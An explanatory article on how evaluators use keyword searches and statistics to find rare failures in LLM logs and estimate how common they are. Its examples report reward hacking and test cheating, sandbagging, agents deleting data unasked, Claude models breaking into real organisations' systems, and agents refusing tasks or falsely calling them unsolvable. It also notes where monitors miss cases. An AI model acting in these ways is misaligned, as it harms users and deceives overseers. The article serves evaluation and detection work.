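# Keyword searches for rare failures in LLM logs, and how to estimate prevalence from an enriched sample

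## What a small random sample can show about rare failures

Companies and researchers that run large language models (LLMs) keep logs, which are stored records of the models' use or testing. A log consists of many transcripts, each covering one conversation or one run of an agent, an LLM that uses tools and works through a series of steps towards a goal. Evaluators read transcripts to look for failures, such as an agent deleting a database without being asked to, or a chatbot giving dangerous advice to someone in a crisis. Many of the failures they care most about are rare, occurring in perhaps one transcript in a thousand or fewer. Evaluators have time to read only a few hundred transcripts with care, which is a very small sample for estimating such low rates.

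Besides the final answer, a transcript holds prompts and instructions, the model's responses and reasoning, its tool calls, whatever the tools returned, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, 2026). All this material can make transcripts long. In *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, an early case study from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, agents built on nine models attempted 71 hacking puzzles and produced 6,390 transcripts, many as long as a novel.

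Most tests of agents report only whether the agent passed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that a pass rate doesn't show whether the agent earned its score, whether the skill would carry over to real use, or whether the agent did something harmful on the way. They examined the logs of τ-Bench Airline, a simulated airline service desk, and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks. Removing those tasks raised the share of tasks that agents solved on all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged over 13 models. Pass rates are even less informative about safety, because an agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly gets the same score as one that never considered it.

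Reading transcripts is slow, though, and at ten minutes each, 300 would take 50 hours and 30,000 would take 5,000 hours. LLM judges can do some of the reading, but Kirgis and colleagues concede that running the best models over million-token transcripts several times can cost too much. Someone also still has to check the judges. Dubois and colleagues used 400 labelled samples to validate a single refusal detector.

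### Finding cases and estimating prevalence

An evaluator reading LLM logs may want to find examples of a failure or to estimate how common it is. These aims call for different ways of choosing what to read.

For the first aim, a handful of real incidents can be enough. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that deletes databases. Such events are rare and easy to confirm by hand, so false alarms are easy to rule out, and the evaluator should focus on not missing any incidents. The transcripts the evaluator reads don't need to resemble the rest of the log. Dubois and colleagues recommend looking where problems are likely, such as in runs that hit a token limit, runs that succeeded suspiciously fast, or conversations about mental health crises, which they would sample at a higher rate than their share of the log. They also warn that this kind of exploration is not rigorous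 evidence.

The second aim, estimating prevalence, is stricter because the evaluator has to know each transcript's chance of entering the sample. Prevalence is the share of transcripts in a stated population that contain the failure. (Evaluators often call this "incidence", which properly means new cases per unit of time or use.) The simplest method is to draw a random sample, which gives every transcript in the log the same known chance. The share of failures in the sample is then an unbiased estimate of the share in the log, subject to random variation. If the chances are unequal but known, the evaluator can correct for them with weights.

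Examples without a prevalence can mislead readers about how much a failure matters. A few striking transcripts prove that an agent can cheat on a test. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that if nearly all the cheating happens in runs the agent failed anyway, it has hardly inflated the score, and only counting the cheating separately in passed and failed runs would show this.

### What counts as one

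Prevalence is a fraction, and the evaluator has to choose its denominator. The AI Security Institute reports that one agent refused in 10% of its attempts, and that several agents often gave up on difficult tasks, with about 30% of their messages saying, in effect, that the task had no solution. These two percentages can't be compared directly, because the first is a share of attempts and the second is a share of messages.

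The unit of counting can change a rate a lot. Suppose that one message in 10,000 contains the failure, independently of the others, and that every transcript has 50 messages. Then about 0.5% of transcripts contain it, which is about fifty times the rate per message. Dubois and colleagues ran 40 hacking tasks ten times each, so a failure in one of the 400 transcripts would be 0.25% of transcripts but 2.5% of tasks. The rate per user can be higher or lower than the rate per transcript. For example, a heavy user who sets off the same failure in 200 transcripts counts as only one affected user.

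Mixing two units in one fraction is worse than using a single awkward unit. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an LLM from 2023. The card reports harmful behaviour on 4 of 328 prompts, a rate of 1.2% per prompt. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. The rate per response, which is closer to what users encounter, can't be calculated because the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses.

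The right unit to count depends on the question. A company that wants to know how many people a failure reached should count users, and a developer checking how often the model produces a certain sentence should count messages. Transcripts are the usual compromise for logs, because recognising a failure often requires reading a whole run. From here on, the unit is the transcript unless another is named, and a transcript with three failures counts once.

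### The chance of seeing nothing

Let p be the prevalence and n the number of transcripts in a random sample. One transcript drawn at random is free of the failure with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, the chance that all n are free of it is that number multiplied by itself n times:

P(no failure in the sample) = (1 − p)ⁿ

At a prevalence of 1%, a random sample of 300 has a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, of containing no failures. At 0.1%, the probability is 74%. For a 95% chance of at least one failure at prevalence p, the sample size n must be large enough that (1 − p)ⁿ is at most 0.05. Kaur lists the required sample sizes.

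| Prevalence | Chance that 300 transcripts contain no failure | Transcripts for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 74% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 97% | 29,956 |

When a failure is ten times rarer, an evaluator has to read about ten times as many transcripts to have the same chance of seeing it. A random sample of 300 transcripts will usually include at least one example of a failure that occurs in 1 in 100 transcripts, but usually no examples of one that occurs in 1 in 1,000.

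Empty samples like these have already made real experiments hard to interpret. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes a study of LLM behaviour in which tool failures occurred at random at preset rates, with 50 trials in each experimental cell. At the three lowest rates, from 0.1% down to 0.01%, none of the 90 cells recorded a real tool failure, and the formula predicts about 88 empty cells. The empty cells therefore reflect the small number of trials and are not evidence of a change in how the models behaved.

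The formula assumes independent draws, which is nearly true of transcripts picked one at a time from a large log. Evaluators do not put transcripts back after reading them. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a service that estimates document counts from samples, notes that the formula slightly overstates the chance of an empty sample as a result, so the error is on the cautious side. With 300 transcripts out of 100,000, the difference is negligible.

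Drawing transcripts in groups, such as all the runs of a few tasks or everything from a few users, does more damage because transcripts within a group tend to fail or succeed together. Kaur uses the standard correction, which divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average group size and ρ is the correlation within groups. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 300 transcripts give about as much information as 158 independent ones. Picking individual transcripts at random avoids this problem for estimates about the log itself, but not for claims about tasks or users that never entered the log.

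### When the sample is clean

Suppose the evaluator reads 300 transcripts and finds no failure. The estimate is zero, but plenty of prevalences above zero could have produced the same result, and the formula gives a way to rule out the high ones. Take the prevalence at which an empty sample would still have had a 5% chance, and treat it as the upper bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

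For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. If a random sample of 300 transcripts contains no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. That result is compatible with up to about 1,000 failures in a log of 100,000 transcripts.

The rule comes from medicine, where Hanley and Lippman-Hand set it out in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for samples above 30. Some surgeons were claiming zero mortality for their own series of operations. The 3 applies at the 95% confidence level, while *SignalCount* uses the 90% level, where the bound is 2.3/n.

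The bound is an upper limit, but people are tempted to use it as an estimate because it is their only number above zero. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that 95% upper bounds, adopted out of caution, can backfire in later calculations. Someone who plans staffing for 1,000 failures because the bound was 1% may be planning for ten or even a hundred times too many. The rule can also give a high bound for a small subgroup simply because few transcripts were read. If 30 Portuguese transcripts contain no failures, for example, the bound is 10%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes the same problem in drug safety, where the rule can assign an unobserved side effect a higher frequency than it really has.

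The rule also assumes that a reader who sees the failure will recognise it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says that any report of zero events should be judged by how many patients the researchers studied and how thoroughly they looked. The 3/n figure accounts only for the number of patients or transcripts.

### One failure in 300

Suppose a log holds 100,000 transcripts. An evaluator reads all 300 transcripts in a random sample and finds one failure. This example keeps the same numbers from here on.

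The estimate of prevalence is 1/300, or 0.33%, which would mean about 333 failures in the log. This estimate is very uncertain, because a sample of 300 could unsurprisingly contain exactly one failure at quite different true prevalences. The probability is 37% if the true prevalence is 0.33%, 22% if it is 0.1%, and 15% if it is 1%.

A confidence interval puts limits on that range. The textbook version takes the observed share p̂ and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). For one failure in 300 transcripts, it runs from −0.32% to 0.99%, although prevalence can't be negative. With no failures, its width is zero, which wrongly implies certainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, document both faults in small LLM evaluations (the CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the textbook formula). In their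 simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Those simulations spread the true rate evenly between 0 and 1, so they provide little evidence about rare events. But the faults near zero follow from the formula itself. With 300 transcripts, its lower end is negative for any count from one to three failures.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, or a Bayesian one, instead. The statistician E. B. Wilson changed one step in 1927. The textbook formula computes the standard error at the observed share, whereas Wilson computed it at each candidate prevalence p and kept every p that lies close enough to the observation:

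(p̂ − p)² ≤ z² · p(1 − p)/n, with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval

Solving this quadratic for p gives the two ends:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

With p̂ = 1/300 and n = 300, the 95% Wilson interval is centered at 0.96% with a half-width of 0.90 percentage points, so it runs from about 0.06% to 1.9%. In the invented log, that is about 60 to 1,900 failures. The lower end depends more on the choice of method. The Clopper-Pearson method, which is more cautious and uses exact binomial probabilities, gives nearly the same upper end, 1.8%, but a lower end of 0.008%.

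Writing the estimate as 0.333% adds no precision, because it still comes from one failure in a sample of 300. Estimates from a sample of this size can only be multiples of a third of a percentage point, so a difference of one failure would have either reduced the estimate to zero or doubled it.

Rereading the same 300 transcripts doesn't narrow the interval either, even if an LLM judge goes over them five times, because the sample size is still 300. Rereading may turn up a failure that the evaluator overlooked or show that the one case was a misreading, and either correction is worth having. But the interval is wide because of the 99,700 transcripts that the evaluator did not draw, and reading the 300 more carefully gives no information about those.

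Reading new transcripts would narrow the interval. If the evaluator read 3,000 and found ten failures, the estimate would again be 0.33%, with a Wilson interval of roughly 0.18% to 0.61%. At ten minutes each, that would take 500 hours, nearly all of it spent on transcripts without failures. However, the evaluator already has one confirmed failure and can use its wording to start a keyword search of the rest of the log.

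## Building the keyword search from the first annotated cases

A keyword search picks out every transcript in the log that contains at least one term from a list. These transcripts are the matches, and all the others are the remainder. The hard part is choosing the terms, because a failure worded differently from everything on the list stays in the remainder. Social scientists have long used such lists to find relevant articles or posts in large collections. Wankmüller (2022), in *A Comparison of Approaches for Imbalanced Classification Problems*, lists 17 studies that did so, using between 1 and 218 keywords. In most of them, the researchers apparently thought up the terms themselves.

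### From notes to search terms

Suppose the evaluator of the invented log has confirmed one failure. A user asked an agent to speed up a slow report, and the agent deleted a database table that it thought was no longer needed. When the user complained, the agent apologised.

Before choosing keywords, the evaluator describes in ordinary language what went wrong in each transcript. In *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*, a guide for LLM developers, Husain and Shankar (2025, revised September 2026) recommend making open-ended notes on at least 30 transcripts before taking suggestions from an AI agent. They advise beginners to note the first error in each transcript, since early errors often cause later ones. The evaluator then groups the notes into types of failure and defines each type in a sentence, such as "the agent permanently deleted data that nobody had asked it to delete".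 Whoever reads the search matches will need these definitions to decide which matches are failures.

The next step is to separate the details specific to this case from those that other cases might share. The table's name is specific to this case, but the deletion command, the agent's guess that the table was unused, its apology and the user's complaint could all appear in other cases. Each can be turned into search terms, such as `DROP TABLE`, "no longer used", "I should have asked" and "restore". Some features are easier to find with a regular expression, which describes a pattern of text. A regular expression can match a deletion command followed by any table name, or match only whole words, so that "test" doesn't match "latest".

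One case shows only one way for the failure to happen. Another agent might use `DELETE FROM`, or remove the file that holds the database, so the evaluator adds search terms for these alternatives. A longer list usually has higher recall (the share of all real failures that the search finds) but lower precision (the share of matches that are real failures). Wankmüller considers low recall slightly worse, because a researcher can throw out irrelevant documents later but never sees the relevant ones that the search missed.

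### Which part of the transcript to search

The same words mean different things in different parts of a transcript. `DROP TABLE` in a tool call means the agent tried to delete a table. In a message to the user, it may be part of an explanation of database commands, and in a tool's output, it may be a line from a file the agent opened. "I should have asked" is worth searching for in the agent's messages and reasoning, and "restore" in the user's messages. Searching every field for every term adds a lot of noise. For example, a term that occurs in a task's standard instructions will match every run of that task.

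A search that covers too few log fields can miss the failure, though. In hacking exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute, one model refused many of its tasks, usually by typing the refusal into the tool for submitting answers. It called that tool about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Searching only the model's ordinary commentary could have missed most of these refusals.

### Terms that people forget

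People are surprisingly bad at thinking of keywords. King, Lam and Roberts (2017), in *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, asked 43 people, mostly politics students at a selective college, to list keywords for finding posts about Obamacare, the American health insurance reform, among 10,000 Twitter posts containing the word "healthcare". The participants could look at a sample of the posts. Their median list had eight words. Of the 149 different words they produced, 66% were each listed by only one person, and no two people gave the same list. When the topic was the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, the figure was 59%.

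Yet almost all the words were recognisably relevant once someone had suggested them. King and colleagues attribute the difficulty of recalling them to a known memory effect, in which seeing more than a few items from a set makes it harder to recall the rest. An evaluator who has just written down "sorry" and "cannot" may find it harder to think of "unable".

The choice of words also affected how negative the discussion appeared. King and colleagues measured the average tone of the posts about the bombing that each person's list retrieved, and it ranged from extremely negative to fairly positive. A search for failures can be biased in the same way. If most of the terms are apologies, it will find agents that noticed their mistake and miss those that never did.

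Their remedy is to let a computer suggest words and a person choose among them. Applied to a log, it would work as follows:

1. Put the confirmed failures in a reference set and the other transcripts in a search set.
2. Train one or more classifiers, which are programs that sort texts into groups, to tell the two sets apart.
3. Collect the transcripts in the search set that a classifier mistakes for members of the reference set. These lookalikes are worded like known failures, so some may be new ones.
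4. For each word in the search set, compare the share of lookalikes that contain it with the share of other transcripts that do. If a word occurs in 5 of 10 lookalikes and 15 of 50 others, it is more typical of the lookalikes (50% against 30%), even though more of the others contain it.
5. Rank the words by how well they separate the two groups, let a person pick the useful ones, and repeat.

King and colleagues tested a single run of this method, with no human choices, on posts about Boston. Its top 145 words had about the same recall as the 145 words that 43 participants had come up with between them, and much higher precision. But this was easier than finding rare failures, because about 30% of the posts were relevant. When they reduced the relevant share to 1%, precision dropped quickly after the first few words. The failure in the invented log is probably rarer than 1%.

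A single confirmed failure is also not enough to train a classifier. King and colleagues suggest that a user without a reference set can build one from a narrow keyword search. The evaluator could search for the wording of the first case, read the results to confirm a few more failures, and run the method on those.

Expanding a keyword list without human involvement looks like a mistake. Wankmüller tested automatic query expansion, which adds related terms to a keyword list, on German tweets about refugees, posts that insult disabled people, and news articles about crude oil. In most settings, the expanded list did worse than the original short list.

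### Reading matches and revising the list

The evaluator runs the search with the first list of terms and reads a random batch of matches for each term, since the first 30 results may all come from the same week or task. Dubois and colleagues note that reading about five turns on either side of a suspicious passage can be more useful than reading the whole transcript. It is also faster, although some failures only make sense in the context of the full run.

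When a failure is rare, even a good search term will usually produce mostly false alarms, so these alone aren't a reason to drop it. An estimated 0.33% of transcripts in the invented log contain the failure. If 5% of a term's matches are real failures, reading them turns up about 15 times as many failures per transcript as reading at random. A batch of 30 matches without a failure doesn't prove that a term is useless either. By the same calculation as for a clean random sample, the term's precision could still be almost 10%. It makes more sense to drop a term if it matches far too many transcripts to be worth the reading time, or if other terms already catch the failures it finds.

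The evaluator can often narrow a noisy term instead of dropping it. King and colleagues built a query for posts about the Paris terrorist attacks of November 2015. The word "paris" alone matched too many unrelated posts, so they required a second word such as "raid" and excluded posts containing "climate" or "conference" to filter out discussion of the climate summit in the same city.

Exclusion terms are risky in long transcripts because a single match removes the whole run. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, so an evaluator who excluded "simulation" to skip harmless exercises could have discarded these transcripts.

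Each new failure among the matches may contain new wording, which the evaluator adds to the list before searching again. Husain and Shankar recommend continuing until new transcripts stop revealing new types of failure or changing the existing ones. This can end a keyword search too early, because every transcript it returns contains a term already on the list. The matches may stop revealing new types of failure long before the evaluator has found all the types in the log.

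### A search for refusals and a search for cheating

Dubois and colleagues describe a keyword search that failed. Their agents were doing worse than expected at hacking exercises, so the researchers read some of the low-scoring transcripts. Several agents had declined to carry out key steps, often calling them "too dangerous". To estimate roughly how common this was, the researchers searched the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry".

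The search found a few refusals. But when they reviewed the results by hand, they saw that models refused in many different ways, especially across model generations, and that some clear refusals contained none of the obvious words. They concluded that refusals were probably affecting the scores but that keywords could not reliably detect or count them. They switched to an automated scanner that used an LLM to read whole transcripts and sort them into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. They still had to widen the definition of an indirect refusal after noticing that some models abandoned a task by claiming it was unsolvable.

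A list of three terms is very short, so its failure doesn't show that a longer one would have failed too. The differences between model generations are a more serious problem, because a list built from one model's transcripts can stop working on the next model's. King and colleagues give a similar example from Twitter, where many people followed news of the Boston bombing through the hashtag #BostonBombings and lost track of the conversation when locals switched to #BostonStrong. An evaluator should read a new batch of transcripts whenever the log starts to include a new model.

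METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, used keywords to help build MALT, a collection of 10,919 agent transcripts published in October 2025. METR wanted real examples of reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score by exploiting the task in a way its designers did not intend. Its staff looked for anomalous scores, had models classify some transcripts, and searched for terms including "cheating", "exploit", "fast path", "hack", "patch", "alignment", "METR" and "evaluations".

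These terms cover several kinds of clue. "Cheating" could be an admission, "fast path" describes a technique, and "METR" suggests that the agent has worked out who is testing it. Several terms, such as "patch", are also common in ordinary software work, so METR had people review every reward-hacking run before including it. MALT contains 103 reward-hacking runs in which nobody had prompted the agent to cheat, though METR warns that the frequency of its labels is weak evidence of how common these behaviours are.

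One of METR's examples shows why it needed other methods besides keyword search. An agent had to speed up a program for training a model. Instead, it linked to the existing reference model and presented that as the result, with a comment about "guaranteeing minimal diff". The comment contains none of the search terms that METR names, but the score would stand out because the training run finishes almost instantly.

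METR also searched existing transcripts for sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability) and found none, so it had to instruct models to sandbag to get examples. The empty search is weak evidence that the models never sandbagged unprompted, because METR thinks some forms of sandbagging can't be detected from transcripts.

### What trace the failure leaves

How well keywords work depends mostly on what text the failure leaves in the transcript. The easiest failures to find produce a fixed string, such as the "command not found" message that appears when an agent calls a program that isn't installed. Dubois and colleagues provide a scanner that looks for this message only in tool outputs and records which command was missing. Some models' own wording is almost as predictable. The UK AI Security Institute found the exact sentence "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" in 30% of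 one model's transcripts. A short keyword list can find nearly all failures of this kind if the log keeps the field where the text appears.

Other failures show up as admissions in the model's reasoning. An agent may write that it wants to look like a weaker model, then make the mistakes it has planned. Such admissions can be strong evidence, but only 4,426 of the transcripts in MALT, about 40%, include reasoning. In the rest, a search of the reasoning field finds nothing, whatever the agent did. METR found that access to reasoning was key to detecting sandbagging with LLM scanners but made little difference for reward hacking, probably because cheating has to appear somewhere in the agent's code or other output.

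Keywords work less well when a model can express the same behaviour in many ways. In the UK AI Security Institute's exercises, models that gave up on difficult tasks did so in very different words. One wrote a letter that began "My dearest friend", and another thanked the user for their participation and said goodbye. Few evaluators would have thought to search for either. The Institute used an LLM to look for messages with the same meaning as a given statement, such as a request for extra information.

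Omissions are the hardest failures to find with keywords, because they leave no words to search for. To find cases where a chatbot failed to give a crisis line to someone who needed one, the evaluator can search for conversations in which the user describes a crisis, then keep those without a phone number or the name of a helpline. This still misses users who describe their situation in unexpected words. For agents that stop too early, metadata may be more useful. In one of METR's examples, an agent gave up after using 50.2% of its tokens (the units of text in which LLM use is measured) on a task that other models and humans had completed.

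### Other ways to choose what to read

*How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?* (Husain and Shankar, 2025, also revised in September 2026) compares random selection with four other methods and describes active learning separately. The table compares the non-random methods with keyword search.

| Method | What it selects | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords and patterns | Transcripts that contain listed terms | Failures in other words, or in none |
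| Metadata outliers | Runs with unusual lengths, scores, delays or tool counts | Failures in runs that look normal |
| Clustering | Examples from each group of similar transcripts | Failures that the grouping doesn't separate from harmless cases |
| User feedback | Transcripts that users complained about | Problems that users don't report |
| LLM scanner | Transcripts that an LLM flags as likely failures | Problems that its instructions don't cover |
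| Active learning | Transcripts whose labels would teach the system most | Types of failure that no label has yet pointed to |

Metadata outliers are a good place to start because the evaluator can find them without knowing how the failure is worded. The UK AI Security Institute noticed that about 30% of one model's transcripts were around 800 messages long. Nearly all the model's messages in those transcripts were refusals. An evaluator could learn the wording of the model's standard refusal from these transcripts and then search for it in shorter ones.

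LLM scanners handle paraphrase much better than keyword searches, but they cost more. In 2025, the Institute paid about £30 to check 90 long transcripts for one statement. At that price, checking all 100,000 transcripts in the invented log would cost about £33,000. This is only a rough guide, because prices have changed and most logs contain shorter transcripts. A scanner also looks mainly for what its instructions describe. In *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave its LLM reviewers an "other" category for cheating that fitted none of the listed types. The evaluator also has to check how often a scanner is wrong before counting anything.

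The two methods can work together. A pattern search takes little compute, so it can select which transcripts the LLM reads. After the break-ins described above, Anthropic carried out a much larger review of about 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The review found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. Finding the known cases again is a useful check, but Claude could not have found incidents in transcripts that the first stage left out.

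Active learning has the best measured advantage over keyword lists, at least for short texts. The system repeatedly selects the documents whose labels would improve it most, and a person labels them. With 1,000 labelled documents, Wankmüller's classifiers beat the best keyword lists on all three tasks. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.19 to 0.48 higher. But she worked with social media posts and news articles, which take much less time to label than agent transcripts. At ten minutes per transcript, 1,000 labels would take about 167 hours. That may be worthwhile for a company that checks for the same failure every month, but it's a lot for a one-off investigation.

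Using more than one method also helps expose the gaps in each. Dubois and colleagues recommend running keyword searches and LLM scanners side by side and reading the transcripts on which they disagree. If the scanner flags a failure that the keywords missed, the failure's wording may belong on the keyword list.

Husain and Shankar advise including some random transcripts in every batch, because these can reveal types of failure that current signals miss. They don't prescribe a share and say that finding the right one takes experimentation. Even a small random portion is worth reading when the keyword list is new, because the evaluator doesn't yet know what the list misses.

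### Freezing the list

When further batches no longer change the list, the evaluator freezes it. The list divides the log into matches and remainder, and the evaluator will sample from each at a known rate. If someone adds a term halfway through the sampling, some transcripts move from the remainder to the matches, and their recorded chances of being read may be wrong. Later changes can go into the next version of the list, which needs its own sample or a careful correction.

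Each version needs a record of:

- the exact terms and patterns, including whether the search ignores capital letters and matches only whole words
- the fields searched, and how many transcripts lack any of them
- the dates and models that the log covers
- the number of matches for each term
- the reason for each change from the previous version.

Every transcript that someone has read also needs a record of whether it was chosen at random, by a particular search term or by another method. The original random sample of 300 must stay identifiable, because it is the only group so far whose failure rate estimates the rate in the whole log. The failures that supplied the search terms need a label too. The list will match them because its terms came from them, so they can't be used to measure how many other failures it finds.

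A frozen list is easy for other people to check. They can see which word caused a match, and they will get the same matches if they rerun the list on the same log a year later. An LLM scanner is harder to reproduce, and Dubois and colleagues advise revalidating it whenever the underlying model changes.

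## Why the enriched sample gives the wrong rate

Suppose the frozen keyword list matches 2,000 of the 100,000 transcripts in the invented log, leaving 98,000 in the remainder. The evaluator reads 200 randomly chosen matches and finds 60 failures, then reads 800 random transcripts from the remainder and finds 2. The combined sample has 62 failures in 1,000 transcripts, or 6.2%.

These 1,000 transcripts are an enriched sample because the evaluator gave likely failures a higher chance of selection. The evaluator read one match in 10, but only about one in 120 of the other transcripts. The sample's 6.2% failure rate is therefore too high to use as an estimate of prevalence in the log, and the evaluator's results confirm this. A prevalence of 6.2% would mean 6,200 failures in the log. Even if every match were a failure, the other transcripts would have to contain 4,200 more, a rate of about 4.3%.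 A random sample of 800 of those transcripts would then contain about 34 failures on average, but the evaluator found 2.

### How the choice of reading sets the rate

The raw rate of a mixed sample is an average of two failure rates. Let a be the share of the transcripts read that are matches, p_M the failure rate among those matches, and p_R the failure rate among the transcripts read from the remainder:

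raw rate = a · p_M + (1 − a) · p_R

In the example, a is 20%, p_M is 60/200 or 30%, and p_R is 2/800 or 0.25%. The formula gives 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 0.25%, which is 6.2%.

The two failure rates depend on the log and the keyword list, but the evaluator chooses a. The table keeps the failure rates fixed and changes only what the evaluator reads.

| Matches read | Remainder transcripts read | Expected failures | Raw rate |
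|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 2.5 | 0.25% |
| 200 | 800 | 62 | 6.2% |
| 500 | 500 | 151 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 300 | 30% |

The log is the same in every row, but the last rate is 120 times the first. Without a correction, the evaluator gets the right rate, about 0.8%, only if matches make up 2% of the sample, as they do in the log, and that sample is no longer enriched.

Reading more transcripts in the same proportions doesn't correct the estimate. For 62 failures in 1,000 transcripts, the 95% Wilson interval is 4.9% to 7.9%. If the evaluator read all 2,000 matches and 8,000 others and found failures at the same rates, the interval would shrink to about 5.7% to 6.7%, but it would still be for the failure rate in the enriched sample rather than in the full logs.

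Each group's rate is still useful. The 60 failures in 200 matches support an estimate that about 30% of matches are failures, as long as the evaluator says the rate applies only to matches. It is a mistake to pool the two groups and treat the result as a rate for the whole log.

### Rates in published collections

The same problem affects published transcript collections such as MALT. METR says that label frequencies in MALT are not meaningful base rates because the sample is biased in several ways, including by which kinds of task tend to produce anomalous scores and which runs people reviewed by hand.

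HCAST, METR's collection of software tasks, caps every score at 1, and many of its tasks are pass or fail, according to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). An agent that cheats on such a task gets the same score as one that solves it honestly. A search for anomalous scores will therefore find more cheating on tasks with open-ended scores, even if agents cheat equally often on both kinds of task.

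A rate calculated from MALT also depends on the denominator, and none of the figures below is the rate at which models cheat on METR's tasks. The 103 unprompted reward-hacking runs are 0.9% of all 10,919 transcripts. They are 1.1% after excluding the 1,505 transcripts in which METR instructed the model to misbehave, and 8.7% of the unprompted runs that someone reviewed by hand.

Researchers who study abusive language online encountered this problem earlier. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, examined six widely used datasets and found that none was a pure random sample. In the two from Twitter, 14.1% and 35.3% of the posts were abusive. The first dataset's creators had estimated that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive.

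How researchers selected posts may not explain all the differences between such datasets. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, pointed out that the six datasets came from different websites, so they tried different selection methods on the same source. Among posts from the Civil Comments platform, searching for topic words such as "immigration" and "feminism" raised the abusive share from 8.1% to 9.3%, and searching for "Trump" alone raised it to 13.6%. But among comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, searching for topic words lowered the share from 9.5% to 6.2%.

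Razo and Kübler conclude that the source of the text can matter more than the sampling strategy. They deliberately chose non-abusive topic words, so a list built from confirmed failures should enrich a sample more reliably. Still, if you know only that a dataset's creators used keywords, you can't be sure whether its raw rate is too high or too low.

### Confirmed matches give a floor

An evaluator who distrusts the 6.2% might instead divide the 60 failures confirmed among the matches by all 100,000 transcripts in the log, which gives 0.06%. If the evaluator read all 2,000 matches and 30% were failures, the count would rise to 600 and the result to 0.6%.

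Both figures are too low, because they treat every unread transcript as harmless. The two failures in the remainder sample are proof that the keywords miss some. Once someone has read every match and labelled it correctly, the relationship is:

confirmed matches ÷ all transcripts = prevalence × recall

If the search finds 70% of failures and the prevalence is 1%, this calculation gives 0.7%. The evaluator doesn't know the recall at this stage, so the result is only a lower bound, and the evaluator can claim only that at least 0.6% of transcripts contain the failure.

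METR reported a floor of this kind for o3, an OpenAI model. An LLM monitor flagged suspicious HCAST runs, people reviewed them, and METR concluded that o3 had cheated in 0.7% of runs, "although we may have missed some instances". To see how much its methods missed, METR compared the monitor with a search for unusually high scores on another set of tasks, using runs by an older Claude model. Of the five cases of cheating found, the monitor caught four and the score search caught three, with two caught by both. METR said that its count might be a significant underestimate.

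MALT's count of 103 reward-hacking runs is also a minimum. METR presumed that 8,229 of the runs were benign without checking them thoroughly, and it expects about 6% of those labels, or roughly 490, to be wrong. Some of the mislabelled runs may show behaviour other than reward hacking.

CAISI found that o4-mini, another OpenAI model, had passed 5 of 498 programming tasks with code that satisfied the tests but didn't properly fix the problem. It found no such cases for several other models. People validated the successful cheating CAISI reported, but CAISI warned that it could have missed cases and that its charts show what its current tool detected, not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model". The 5 cases mean that o4-mini's rate was at least 1%, but a count of zero gives no useful lower bound for the other models.

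The count is a lower bound only if someone reads the matches. In the invented log, 2% of transcripts match, but 70% of those are harmless, so counting every match as a failure would give too high a rate. As a real example, *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) compared regular expressions for refusals with the majority judgment of three people on 200 random responses. The two agreed on 80%, and the patterns classified half of all responses as refusals, more than the people did.

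Other pattern searches have been more accurate. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), phrase matching agreed with human labels on 90% of responses, compared with 96.3% for a trained classifier. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) checked 67 responses that their filter had removed as refusals and confirmed that 63 were refusals. A pattern's accuracy varies too much between datasets for an evaluator to assume that unread matches are failures.

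### Comparisons between models and over time

A search with imperfect recall undercounts every model's failures, so it is good enough for comparing models only if it misses the same proportion of each model's failures.

Take two invented models, each with 200 failures in 50,000 transcripts. The first usually apologises after deleting data, and the second usually writes a neutral status report. A keyword list with several apologies on it finds 70% of the first model's failures and 35% of the second's. Someone reads all the matches and confirms 140 failures for the first model and 70 for the second. The second now seems twice as safe, although both fail in 0.4% of transcripts. In general:

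ratio of confirmed counts = ratio of true counts × ratio of recalls

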